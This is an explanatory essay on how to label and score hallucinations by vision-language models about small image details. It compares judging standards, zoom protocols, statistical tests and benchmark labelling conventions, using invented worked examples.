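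A team can test the effect of resolution alone by shrinking copies of one image. *Introduction and Testing of a Monitoring and Colony-Mapping Method for Waterbird Populations* started with an aerial survey at half a centimetre per pixel and made copies at 1, 2.5, 5 and 7 centimetres per pixel, so every bird was in the same place and position in each. This removes the differences in date and angle that complicate the drone and satellite comparison, but it doesn't reproduce the extra haze between a higher camera and the ground.

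If annotators control the zoom, the team should check the page's log to see whether they used it. *TurkEyes* (2020) describes a phone interface that keeps such a log, and calculates the zoom level as the area of the full image divided by the area of the visible region. For the aerial photo at full zoom in a panel of 1,200 by 900 pixels, this ratio is about 44. An annotator whose zoom level never rises above 1 has judged every claim in the default view, even if they were instructed to zoom in.

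Different annotators should judge the two views of a claim, since someone who has already seen the sharp car can't forget it. But then one group might be stricter than the other. To balance this, the team can divide both the annotators and the claims into two halves, at random:

| | First half of the claims | Second half of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | default view | full zoom |
| Group B | full zoom | default view |

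Every claim gets one label in each view, and an unusually strict group affects both views about equally.

### An example with 400 claims

Suppose a team tests 400 claims like this and gets the following labels. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Correct at full zoom | Hallucination at full zoom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the default view | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Correct in the default view | 248 | 12 | 260 |
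| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

The hallucination rate falls from 35% (140 of 400 claims) to 23% (92 of 400), though the model's answers are the same. The labels of 72 claims change, 60 from hallucination to correct and 12 from correct to hallucination.

Could this be chance? If the view made no difference to the rate, a label that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so we'd expect about 36 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other,

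$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-12)^2}{60+12}=32.$$

Chance gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 32 or higher less than once in ten million. The formula leaves out the 328 claims whose labels stayed the same, because they contain no information about the direction of change. They still affect the size of the difference, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16 points.

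When there are few changes, the team should calculate the probability exactly, treating each change as a fair coin toss. With ten changes, at least nine must go in the same direction for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends the same idea to more than two labels. Manzini and colleagues used it to compare labels between stages of review.

The result shows that the view affects the labels, but it doesn't show which labels are right. The 60 claims relabeled as correct might describe real cars that nobody could see in the default view, but some might describe pale skips that looked like cars once enlarged. Finding out requires checking some of the claims against better evidence, such as a closer photo.

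### Measuring ordinary disagreement

People disagree even when they see the same image. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera frames into five classes, including "clear", "cloudy" and "obscured". Pairs of people chose the same class only 47% of the time, despite written rules. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes. A hallucination label usually has fewer options, so agreement should be higher, but some labels will still change when a second person judges the same claim.

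To measure ordinary disagreement between annotators, the team should have another annotator judge the same 400 claims in the default view. Suppose 40 labels change, 21 from hallucination to correct and 19 the other way. The hallucination rate moves by half a percentage point, and McNemar's test gives a statistic of 0.1, which is no evidence of a real difference. So ordinary disagreement changes about 10% of the labels, but it doesn't explain why 60 of the 72 changes between the two views went in the same direction.

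The repeat is even more useful when the changes between views are balanced. If 36 labels had changed in each direction, the hallucination rate would have stayed at 35% and McNemar's test statistic would have been zero. But 72 labels would have changed between views, compared with 40 in the repeat, so the view would still have affected many individual labels. That matters if the team trains a model on the labels, because each label then counts separately.

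Schild and de Melo found the same problem with average accuracy when they altered images for models. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong with the original images. Only 11.4% of all questions stayed wrong in every version, while 38.7% were originally wrong but became right in at least one altered version. Some answers that were originally right also became wrong. These changes partly cancel out, so an average over all questions can hide them.

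A repeat also guards against the common mistake of rechecking only the claims that annotators marked as hallucinations. In such a sample, labels can only change from hallucination to correct. If ordinary disagreement affects 15% of these labels, rechecking 200 of them will change 30 to correct even if the annotators see exactly the same screen as before. A team should therefore sample from all the claims, including those that annotators approved.

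### Applying the result to a whole dataset

A change caused by the view should be largest for small objects. The 72 changes in the example might be distributed like this:

| Pixels on target in the default view | Claims | Hallucination to correct | Correct to hallucination | Fall in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 100 | 34 | 3 | 31 points |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 18 | 3 | 15 points |
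| 8 to 16 | 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 points |
| Over 16 | 100 | 2 | 3 | −1 point |

If the rate had fallen by about 12 points at every size, the team would have needed to look for another explanation, such as a difference in the instructions.

The table also shows that the overall figure of 12 points depends on the mix of sizes in the sample. Most datasets contain fewer tiny details than this one. If the four sizes make up 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% of the team's real claims, the expected fall is

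$$0.05\times 31+0.10\times 15+0.25\times 3-0.60\times 1=3.2\ \text{points}.$$

For this dataset, the team might use full zoom only for claims about details smaller than 8 pixels. These make up 15% of the claims but account for nearly all of the change in labels.

All these calculations treat the claims as independent. That's a poor assumption if many of them come from the same photo, since one hazy photo could produce ten changes at once. Similarly, Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals may be too narrow because one annotator labelled many buildings. The simplest solution is to take one claim per photo. If there aren't enough photos for that, the team can draw whole photos at random, with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results then gives a more realistic confidence interval.

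## Whose view should decide: the scene, the file, the model's input or an ordinary viewer

Once a team knows that its labels depend on the view, it has to decide what a claim must satisfy to pass. There are four main candidates:

- **Scene standard:** the claim was true of the scene when the camera took the photo.
- **File standard:** the original file supports the claim, and the annotator may zoom in fully to check.
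- **Model-input standard:** the model input supports the claim, including every crop the model received before it answered.
- **Ordinary-viewer standard:** most people with normal eyesight would agree with the claim after looking at the photo on a stated screen, with a stated amount of zooming.

A claim that fails the chosen standard is labeled a hallucination. Nobody seems to have published these four standards as a set, so the arguments for and against them are mostly analysis, apart from particular researchers' positions.

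Two of the standards depend on what it means for an image to support a claim. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, uses a strict test on text. Language models answer questions about small tables in which one field is missing, and a program tries every value that the field could have. If the correct answer depends on the value, a definite answer has no support, even if it happens to be right. Images rarely allow such a clean test, because some odd object could produce almost any small group of pixels. A practical version uses probability. A version $V$ of the image supports a claim $c$ if

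$$P(c \mid V) \ge t,$$

where $P$ is the probability that a well-informed judge would give the claim after seeing $V$ and nothing else of the scene, and $t$ is a bar that the team sets in advance. With $t = 0.95$, as many as one in twenty supported claims may be false. The surroundings count as evidence.

### Verdicts on the white car

Suppose Claude receives the whole aerial photo and cannot zoom, and "there is a white car" can only refer to the 20-pixel car. The ordinary viewer views it on a desktop monitor and doesn't zoom either.

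| Standard | The car is white | The car is grey | The car is grey but looks white in the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | passes | fails | fails |
| File (20 pixels) | passes | fails | passes |
| Model input (5.5 pixels) | fails | fails | fails |
| Ordinary viewer (3 pixels) | fails | fails | fails |

The model-input verdict on the white car is the least certain. By the Johnson formula, about 23% of people would recognise a car at 5.5 pixels, so the input gives fair evidence of something white but weak evidence of a car. A judge who gives the parking space a lot of weight might put the probability of a car at 90%, which would pass if the threshold were lower. The ordinary-viewer verdict depends on how far the viewer may zoom in. With full zoom, it matches the file standard in all three columns.

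If the car is grey and looks grey, the claim that it is white fails under every standard, because even a small copy of the photo usually keeps enough colour to contradict it. A team that tests its instructions only on plainly false claims may therefore never notice which standard its annotators use. Labels differ between standards when a true claim concerns a small detail or when the photo is misleading.

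### What published definitions leave open

Text researchers have long used "hallucination" in two ways. *FaithBench* (2024) distinguishes text that is not factual from text that is unfaithful to its input, and concentrates on the second kind. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is unfaithful, and so a hallucination in this second sense, although it is true. For images, factuality roughly corresponds to the scene standard and faithfulness to the model-input standard.

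Definitions for images usually refer to "the image" without choosing a version:

- Neuhaus and Hein's annotators judged whether an object was "visible in the image".
- Mickus and colleagues judge claims against the input image, and their guidelines also count claims that are "more specific than it should be, given the provided image".
- *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting hallucinations, defines an invention as something mentioned "despite not being present in the image".
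- *Mirage Probes* (2026) summarises earlier research as being mainly about the assertion of content "not present in the input image".

For the aerial photo, any of these wordings could refer to the 20-pixel car, the 5.5-pixel car or the 3-pixel car. "Input image" suggests the version the model received, but an annotator who opens the user's uploaded file could reasonably call that file the input too.

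*DASH* is clearer that a model answering "yes" isn't hallucinating if the object is in the photo, whatever led it to that answer, even a lucky guess.

*Tone Matters* (2026) avoids the choice by asking about details known to be missing or illegible. It counts a specific name or number as a hallucination, but not a refusal or a suitably uncertain answer. This works well when the detail is unreadable in every version of the image, but it doesn't settle the case of the white car, which is clear in the original file.

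It also matters which version of a video is judged. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators decide from each clip whether a question was answerable, visible clues only narrowed down the answer, or nothing visible was relevant. They then tested GPT-6.1 Terra on at most 32 still frames per clip, taken one second apart. A detail that appears only between two frames could make a question answerable from the clip but not from the frames the model received.

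Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state what the model can observe. They consider FavaBench, a text benchmark, relatively well specified because its logs record which documents the model retrieved. For images, a saved copy of the model's input would provide the same kind of record.

### The case for the model-input standard

The argument for judging a claim by the model input has three premises:

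1. A model should assert a claim only if it has enough evidence for it.
2. A model's evidence about the details of a photo is the model input.
3. A hallucination label should mark the claims that a model should not have asserted.

It follows that a claim should get a hallucination label when the model input doesn't support it.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, build the first premise into their scoring. In their benchmark, DriveAnswer, the model gets each of 20,151 questions about traffic scenes twice, once with all the camera views and moments needed to answer and once with at least one of them missing. The model should answer the first version and decline to answer the second, so a correct answer to the second counts as a failure. The premise needs one qualification, because a model can offer a guess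 if it presents it as a guess. Zhang and colleagues expect it to do so when clues narrow down the answer without settling it.

The second premise is nearly right, but a prompt can also contain evidence, for example if the user writes that they are looking for their white car. The annotator should therefore see the prompt along with the image. General knowledge affects how a judge interprets a pale patch in a parking space, but nobody can work out the colour of this particular car from it.

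Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for claims that are false according to the chosen reference world, and they advise using the label "unknown" for claims that can't be evaluated. In one of their examples, a model with no document to consult names the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. Whether its answer is a hallucination depends on who won the prize, not on what the model could look up. If the scene is the reference world, then a true claim about the white car isn't a hallucination, however little of the car the model saw. Mickus and colleagues disagree, at least about factual claims that can't be checked against an image.

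This dispute is partly about terminology. A team that records true but unsupported claims separately can call them "lucky guesses" without losing information. If a team has only one label, it must decide whether a lucky guess is more like a correct observation or an invention.

### Objections to the model-input standard

A label under this standard describes one answer based on one set of pixels, so a later change in the limits doesn't affect it. Newer models may receive more detail. With newer Claude models, the car went from 3.2 pixels to 5.5, and another increase in the limits could bring it above the bar. Vohra and Xu warn that vendors can change their resizing rules, and Shi and colleagues observe that solutions tuned for one model become outdated with the next.

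The objection is stronger when a team wants to reuse the label, for example on the same sentence from a newer model. Mickus and colleagues point out that datasets of model answers may in any case no longer represent current systems by the time they are published. A team can reduce the loss by recording how large the detail is in the original file. When the limits change, it can recalculate the pixels on target and relabel only the claims that might cross the threshold.

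**Two models can get different verdicts on the same sentence.** The car has about 12 pixels in the input for Qwen3.8-27B, as hosted, and 5.5 in the input for Claude. By the Johnson formula, 82% of people would recognise the car at the larger size and 23% at the smaller. If both models wrote "there is a white car", Qwen's claim might therefore pass and Claude's fail. Similarly, if two witnesses gave the same statement about the car, the one who stood beside it would be in a position to do so, but the one at the far end of the street would not.

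Judging answers by the model's input makes models harder to compare, because a difference in hallucination rates could come from how the models behave or from how much their services shrink images. This standard also can't be applied to text without a model input. People wrote 1,600 of the 20,000 answers in the dataset by Mickus and colleagues, to test hallucination detectors on errors that don't depend on any model, and only the other three standards can label those answers.

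**Judging a model by the input it receives excuses errors caused by low resolution.** At OpenAI's "low" setting, the car covers 1.3 pixels. A model that receives this shrunken copy and never mentions cars doesn't hallucinate any, but it is useless to someone looking for one. And if shrinking makes a pale skip look convincingly like a white car, the model can report a white car without being marked wrong, even though the user gets a false statement.

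The usual reply is that hallucination is only one kind of failure, and a team should count the others separately. Nguyen and colleagues report that the five models they tested declined to answer between 6.5% and 17.4% of the time when the evidence was sufficient. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about a software agent that isn't sure whether a web page has a "Submit" button. The agent avoids a false claim by admitting this, but it still fails to submit the form.

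This reply works only if the team measures those other failures against the original file. Judged against the 1.3-pixel copy, an answer that leaves out the car is appropriate. A team that measured only hallucinations, and judged them against the model's input, could lower the resolution, see more cautious answers, and conclude that the product had improved.

The most serious practical problem is that people can't judge what a model can get from 6 pixels. Shi and colleagues' tests showed that models differ widely in how large a target must be for them to find it. An annotator who squints at an enlarged copy of the model's input is measuring human vision, and some models may do better.

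In principle, the standard depends on what information the pixels contain, not on how well a particular viewer uses it. A team can test this without relying on annotators' eyesight by taking photos of known objects, shrinking them until the objects have 5.5 pixels, and questioning the model about each object. Suppose the model outputs "white car" for 70 out of 100 white cars but only 5 out of 100 other pale objects. That output is then 14 times as likely when the object is a white car. If half of the pale objects in such lots are white cars, the output is right 93% of the time. If only a fifth are, it is right 78% of the time.

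A result like this shows that the small copies contain useful evidence, because a model can't tell the objects apart using information it never received. If a model fails, the copies may still contain that evidence, since a better model might succeed with the same pixels.

Some researchers use another model as the judge. In *EviSeek* (2026), an agent gathers images before answering a question, and GPT-5.5 grades the images the agent had when it answered. Decisive evidence scored 1, relevant but inconclusive evidence 0.5, and no decisive evidence 0. GPT-5.5 received the correct answer but not the agent's. Having the correct answer could lead it to overrate faint evidence, much as reading the claim first can influence an annotator. The service running GPT-5.5 may also shrink the images again.

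Another option is to replace the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *VIEWCRAFT* (2026) supplied material from the wrong film and estimated that answers were still correct 19% of the time (interval 11% to 30%). For the aerial photo, a team could paint asphalt over the car before shrinking the image. If the model still reports a white car there, the car's pixels probably weren't the reason for its answer.

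**A model that can zoom can change its own input.** Suppose Claude could have requested a crop that kept all 20 of the car's pixels, but it answered from the whole photo. Its claim fails under the model-input standard, although one more request would have supplied the evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in a simulated world, where an agent's ability to see an object may depend on whether it picked up a lamp earlier.

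One reply is to treat every crop the model could have requested as part of its input. But if the tool crops the original file, those crops together contain everything in the file, so the model-input standard becomes the file standard. A model that guesses without requesting a crop then gets credit for evidence it never received.

If evidence that a model could have requested counted as support, answers that were right by accident would look the same as answers based on a check. In Bronder's experiments, Qwen3-32B was given 64 cases where a table lacked a necessary field, and it made 21 definite claims without using the one tool call that would have supplied the field. Ten of the claims were wrong and eleven were right by accident. When a controller forced the check, Qwen corrected all ten errors and kept the eleven correct answers. These were artificial text tasks, and a Gemma 4 model in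 a related test used the tool every time, so the numbers don't predict how often models neglect to zoom.

The crops a model could have requested are more relevant when it declines to answer. "I can't tell what colour the car is" is accurate for a 5.5-pixel view, but it's a poor answer if the model could have zoomed in. A sensible rule is to judge assertions by the crops the model received and refusals by the crops it could have requested.

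### The case for the scene, and its problems

People usually ask about a photo because they want to know about the world, which is a reason to judge answers by what was in the scene. Someone searching for a stolen white car wants to know whether it is there, regardless of whether the evidence is 5.5 pixels or 20. Under this standard, the correct label is also the same for every model, screen and annotator, and it doesn't change over time.

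What was in the scene often can't be determined from a photo alone. The storm-damage labels, for example, weren't checked by ground inspections. The scene standard is practical when there are other records. Nguyen and colleagues could use it because their photos came from a driving dataset with object annotations, tracks of objects over time and maps, which they used to establish the facts and kept hidden from the models. Few photo collections have similar records.

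Many true claims also require no observation. If a lot holds ten cars and each has a one-in-four chance of being white, the probability that at least one is white is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} = 0.94.$$

A model that writes "there is a white car" about every such lot will be right 94% of the time under the scene standard without using the images. A car's location is much harder to guess, so a team that uses this standard should prefer claims about particular objects.

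### The case for the file, and its problems

The original file is the same for everyone, so annotators who disagree can open it at full size and point to the pixels, and someone else can repeat the check years later. Judging against the file also produces one verdict per sentence, which makes it convenient for comparing models. If a claim is wrong because a service shrank the photo, it still counts against the product, as it should from a customer's point of view.

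The drawback is that some claims pass although the model had no good evidence for them. *VIEWCRAFT* divides correct answers into two groups. If $E$ means that the model had the evidence it needed in legible form, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\,P(\text{correct}\mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{correct}\mid \text{not } E).$$

Suppose the model's input supports an answer to 60% of questions about small details. The model gets 95% of these right and guesses correctly on half of the other 40%. Its accuracy is 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77, and 26% of its correct answers are guesses. If the file shows all of the details, labels based on the file will mark all of these guesses as correct.

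That share is plausible. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) supplied evidence in layers and recorded when models committed to an answer. Nearly three in ten correct answers came before the layer that supported them. Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy was 83.0%, but only 58.8% when answers given too early didn't count. Stronger models gave a smaller share of unsupported answers, but still gave some. Late evidence differs from low-resolution evidence, but in both cases accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model observed the answer or guessed it.

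Judging the model against the file can also be too harsh. If resizing removes the car completely from the model's input and the model says the space is empty, the answer is wrong about the file but is the natural reading of the pixels the model received. Calling it a hallucination correctly warns the user, but it leads an engineer to look for a fault in the model when the fault is in the resizing.

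### The case for an ordinary viewer, and its problems

Many users read a description next to the photo. If they can't find the white car it mentions, they may stop trusting the description, even if it is correct. A standard based on what ordinary people see would measure whether users can find what the description mentions. Annotators need no special equipment to apply it, since they can view the page as a user would. Projects that let annotators label from the default view have in effect chosen this standard, perhaps without meaning to.

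The ordinary-viewer standard goes wrong when a model has seen more than the viewer. Suppose Claude requests a full-size crop and correctly reports a white car. Claude had 20 pixels of the car, but a person looking at the default view has 3 and will rarely recognise it, so a true and well-supported claim is labelled a hallucination. This will happen more often as models get better at zooming, and a standard meant to protect users would discourage the descriptions that help them most. The people most affected would be those who use a model because they can't see the photo well.

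An ordinary viewer's verdict depends on how far they are allowed to zoom. Without zoom, this standard penalises a model for correctly describing details the viewer can't see, while full zoom makes it the same as the file standard. The verdict also depends on the screen, since the same car looks much smaller on a phone than on a desktop monitor. It may be better for the product to show the crop next to the sentence, so that an ordinary viewer can check the claim. This would largely remove the conflict.

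### Recording two judgements

A team can use two separate labels, one for whether the claim is true and one for whether the model's input supported it.

People who evaluate summaries have for years judged whether a claim is true separately from whether the source supports it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators first marked content that the source document didn't support, then used Wikipedia and Google Search to help judge whether those summaries were still true. For one system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the document and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applied the same distinction to individual names and other entities. The closest equivalent for images comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who establish what is true of the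 scene separately from whether the supplied views justify saying it.

The claim "there is a white car" can fall into one of four cases, depending on two judgements. The numbers are invented to show how 100 claims about small details might divide among these cases.

| | The model input supports the claim | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 70: the model saw a white car in a full-size crop | 12: the model guessed from 5.5 pixels and was right |
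| **False** | 4: the crop showed a grey car that looked white in the sun | 14: the model guessed and was wrong, or misread a car that looked grey |

A single label would depend on the chosen standard only for the 12 lucky guesses and the 4 misleading photos. The 14 claims in the last cell include two kinds of failure: the model misread the input, which shows a grey car, or it made something up when the input shows only a speck. Annotators can distinguish these failures if they can answer "contradicts" as well as "supports" and "doesn't settle it".

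In DriveAnswer, high accuracy did not mean that a model would decline to answer when evidence was missing. On questions about whether road users were moving, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% correctly when it had all the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on only 1.1%. Gemma-4-12B was less accurate, at 76.3%, but did both on 33.9%. DriveAnswer removed evidence by taking out views or moments, not by shrinking the photos, so the percentages may be different for small details.

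The main drawback is a second round of work. The team has to save a copy of the model input and show it to annotators as well as the original. One person can make both judgements if they judge the model input first and can't change that answer after opening the original file.

Most claims don't need a second judgement. If a car spans 200 pixels in a sharp model input, the input almost certainly shows it. If 15% of claims are about details small enough to be doubtful, and only those get a second judgement, a team needs 115 judgements per 100 claims instead of 200.

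Borderline cases take more work to label. Nguyen and colleagues used automatic checks for clear cases, sent partial or ambiguous evidence to human reviewers, and left out cases that remained ambiguous. Someone labelling small details can't leave these out as easily, because a car close to the threshold size is exactly the kind of case in question. There is some evidence that people can make the judgement consistently. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently sort 60 questions by how much evidence the video gave, and the annotators agreed on 57. But the sample is small, and although the full dataset includes 364 questions about things that were in view but too small or blurred, Zhang and colleagues don't report agreement for those alone.

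### Matching the standard to the purpose

A **user-facing error rate** should measure whether the model's claims are true. The team should use the scene standard where it has reliable records, and otherwise the original file at full zoom, which is the best substitute available. In the invented example, 18 of the 100 claims are false. A team with only the file would probably approve the four grey cars that look white and report 14 errors. Lucky guesses do little harm to this rate, because the unlucky ones already count as errors. But the rate may not carry over to other photos, since a model that guesses "white" will do worse in a lot full of black taxis.

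A **diagnosis of the model** needs both judgements. The input failed to support 26 of the 100 claims. Twelve of those turned out to be true, but that has no bearing on the cause. For these 26 claims, engineers can send larger images or crops, or get the model to express doubt. More pixels won't help if the model misread a car that its input showed clearly. *EviSeek* gives an example of this kind of diagnosis. As the agent's total error rate fell, a larger share of the remaining errors had visual support, and for one of its two models the better evidence only partly turned into correct answers. Finding more evidence would do little to fix such errors.

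The model-input standard is the natural starting point for a training signal, since a model can't learn to use pixels it never receives, and approving its lucky guesses rewards guessing. The four claims that were supported but false need a separate decision, because approving them would reward false sentences, while marking them as hallucinations would penalize the model for a misleading photo. Leaving them out would remove only 4% of the examples.

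The ordinary-viewer standard is useful for finding out which claims users can check for themselves. It works better as an extra measurement than as a hallucination label. If most people can't find the white car in the default view but it's clearly visible in the file, the product should show them a crop of it.

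## How to label and score details that cannot be made out

An annotator may open the original file, zoom in on the relevant parking space and still see only a pale smear. The team then needs a label for the claim "there is a white car" and a rule for how that label affects the model's score. Some image datasets ignore such details, some accept "cannot tell" as an answer, and some penalize the model for claims that annotators cannot confirm.

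### Ignore flags and cannot-tell answers

PASCAL VOC was a yearly competition in finding objects in photographs. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues) describes its "difficult" flag, which covers objects that are hard to detect because of "small size, illumination, image quality or the need to use significant contextual information". The scoring doesn't penalise a program for missing or finding a flagged object. Size alone doesn't decide whether an object is flagged, and a distant car in one of the paper's photos still counts. One of the organisers applied the flag to keep it consistent.

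Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, give the example of an object that is "clearly visible but unidentifiable without substantial use of context". A speck that people call a car because it sits in a parking space fits this description.

KITTI is a dataset of street scenes for self-driving research. Under the rules in KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), detections in "don't care" areas "do not count as false positive", and neither do detections below a minimum height of 25 or 40 pixels. According to the dataset's readme file, which the blog post *『笔记』KITTI* reproduces, these areas contain objects without labels, "for example because they have been too far away from the laser scanner". Annotators had drawn the boxes in laser scans, so a distant car could be clearly visible in the photograph but have no label.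 Without the "don't care" rule, correctly detecting that car would count as a false positive.

An ignore rule has to cover the model's answers as well as the reference labels. Until April 2017, KITTI's scoring program removed small objects from the labels but kept the detections of them. In the "easy" category, which requires a height of at least 40 pixels, a correct detection of a 30-pixel car therefore counted as an error. A team would make the same mistake if it deleted tiny cars from its reference list but still checked every car a model mentions against that list.

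Two other datasets deal with unreadable details directly. COCO-Text, a collection of text in everyday photographs, divides text into legible and illegible and transcribes only the legible text. VizWiz contains questions about photos that blind people took, many of which are blurred. Its annotators can answer "unanswerable", and a model that gives the same answer gets credit.

| Dataset | Label | Effect on the score |
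|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | "difficult" | Finding or missing the object makes no difference |
| KITTI | "DontCare" | Detecting something there is not an error |
| COCO-Text | illegible | No transcription exists to compare a reading with |
| HalDec-Bench | "unknown" | The sentence drops out of the scoring |
| VizWiz | "unanswerable" | Giving this answer can earn full marks |
| M-HalDetect | "Unsure" | Counts as inaccurate in the reward-model data |

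Ignore flags suit a test of how many objects a program can find, but they are a poor fit for hallucinations because nothing a model writes about an ignored region affects its score. If a photo contains ten ignored specks, a model that calls them all white cars scores the same as one that describes them as unidentifiable. The "Unsure" rule in M-HalDetect penalises the first model, but it also treats a claim that nobody could check like one that the image contradicts. Only the VizWiz approach gives the second model credit for answering that the specks can't be identified.

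### How SHEEP handles unverifiable claims

SHEEP, the dataset by Mickus and colleagues, has no cannot-tell label. Five vision-language models produced most of the answers in the dataset, in English, French, Italian and Chinese, and people wrote the rest. Many of the questions are likely to cause mistakes, such as those about the legs of a three-legged cat. Three annotators read each answer next to its image, highlighted the wrong words, and chose a type for each error, such as invention or miscounting.

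SHEEP's definition of hallucination includes unsupported content, so Mickus and colleagues have annotators mark factual claims that can't be verified from the image. In their guidelines, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photo shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. By this rule, an annotator who can't make out the smear should highlight "white car", just as they would if the parking space were clearly empty. They can note their uncertainty only in a comment box.

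The extent of the exemption for hedged wording is unclear. In the main text of their paper, Mickus and colleagues justify it by saying that they want models to express doubt, but their detailed guidelines exempt only the hedging words. Annotators should still judge whether the image supports the claim behind them. In "what looks like a white car", they could skip "what looks like" and still highlight "white car", so the model would gain nothing by expressing doubt.

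The dataset gives each character of the answer a probability based on how many of the three annotators highlighted it: 0.33 for one, 0.67 for two and 1 for all three. In one published example, a model describes a black sheep as grazing. All three annotators marked an invention, but one highlighted the entire answer and the others highlighted shorter, different passages. About a quarter of the characters therefore have a probability of 0.33, even though all three agreed that the answer contained a hallucination.

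Such partial agreement is common. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the competition that uses SHEEP. It reports that 80 to 86% of the highlighted characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, counted highlighted passages in the English data instead and found that 71.2% were marked by only one annotator. Long passages weigh more in a count of characters, which may explain part of the difference.

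These figures don't measure the effect of resolution, and neither team reports how much of the disagreement concerned small or blurred details. Ehsan and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to uncertainty about where a hallucination begins and ends. Another cause is general knowledge that is correct but hard to verify, such as a location inferred from the scenery. Annotators also disagreed about whether an answer contained any hallucination at all. The agreement coefficient that Mickus and colleagues report for randomly chosen answers (0.41) implies that two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time.

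Graded probabilities preserve disagreement between annotators, but they don't show whether a detail was unreadable or an annotator was careless. Suppose a smear is equally likely to be a car or a skip, and three annotators each have to guess which it is. A quarter of the time they will all choose the same label by chance, and the label will look certain. The rest of the time they will split two to one, as they might if one of them had overlooked an obvious car. A cannot-tell label would record the doubt whether their guesses agreed or not.

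The competition's scoring adds to the problem because one of its three measures treats a character as hallucinated if even one annotator marked it, according to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. Most of the text a detector has to find for this measure therefore depends on one person's judgement. The other two measures compare probabilities, so they give more weight to agreement among annotators.

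A blank result is also ambiguous, because the detector may have found the answer correct or been unable to decide. Annotators marked nothing in 15.5 to 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, while the competing detectors marked nothing in 30.7 to 46.0%. The organisers acknowledge that their measures don't capture this behaviour and suggest adding one that does.

### What disappears when a team drops the hard cases

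Removing doubtful items makes a benchmark easier to defend, because the remaining answers are harder to dispute. Neuhaus and Hein left out ambiguous questions when they built RePOPE. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, similarly built POPE-R by correcting POPE's labels and removing cases too difficult "even for humans". After these changes, accuracy on the version of POPE with randomly chosen objects rose from 85.8% to 91.2% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 91.0% for Gemini-Pro-Vision.

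Lin and colleagues don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the removals. They report the same share of "yes" answers before and after the revision, which would be unlikely if they had removed many questions. The corrections therefore probably account for most of the increase, unless they didn't recalculate that share. Most of their examples of ambiguous cases are disputes about words, such as whether a table with a bag on it is a dining table. A sharper photo wouldn't settle those, so removing them does little harm.

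Removing questions about unreadable details does more damage. Suppose a benchmark has 900 clear questions and 100 about details that can't be made out in the image. Two models each get 95% of the clear questions right. On the other 100, one model always gives a confident answer and the other always says it can't tell. Dropping those 100 questions gives both models a score of 95%, although one made 100 unsupported claims and the other made none.

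A dataset can also lose hard cases before anyone labels it. Mickus and colleagues told the people who wrote answers for SHEEP to include only mistakes that a reader could discover from the image. Annotators agreed more often about these answers (agreement coefficient 0.57) than about the models' answers (0.41 for the random sample). The writers also aimed for one clear mistake per answer, which could also explain the higher agreement. But a team that selects items for high agreement will probably have fewer details near the threshold size.

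Everingham and colleagues kept difficult objects in their dataset and marked them, so that the data would still be useful once programs could handle such objects. The same approach works for hallucination labels. A team can publish one score for claims that can be settled from the image and another for claims that can't. KITTI does something similar with its "hard" category. People had failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in that category, so a program can be expected to find at most 98% of them. The site therefore gives the "hard" results for reference and ranks programs by the "moderate" category.

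### A label set for small details

The following labels assume the team judges claims against the original file. To judge claims against the model input as well, annotators can first apply the same labels using the saved copy.

| Label | When to use it | "There is a white car" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The image gives enough evidence for the claim | At full zoom, a white car is recognisable |
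| Contradicted | The image gives enough evidence against the claim | The car is clearly red, or the space is clearly empty |
| Cannot tell at full zoom | The annotator has inspected the right region at full zoom and still can't decide | A pale smear could be a car or a skip |
| Visible only after zooming | Added to "supported" or "contradicted" if the default view didn't settle the claim | A speck in the default view turns out to be a white car |

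"Visible only after zooming" describes how the annotator reached a verdict, so it needs to accompany a verdict. The page can add it automatically if annotators judge each claim twice. Their instructions could read:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims about objects, colours, text, numbers and positions.
2. Judge each claim in the default view. "Cannot tell yet" is an acceptable answer, and the page saves it before you continue.
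3. Open the relevant region at full zoom and judge the claim again.
4. Choose "contradicted" for a missing object only if you would have been able to see it at this resolution.
5. If you still can't decide, choose "cannot tell at full zoom" and give a reason: too few pixels, blur, poor light, or something in the way.
6. If you can see the object but don't know whether the word applies to it, report a problem with the definition instead.
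7. If you ran out of time before searching the whole region, choose "search not finished".

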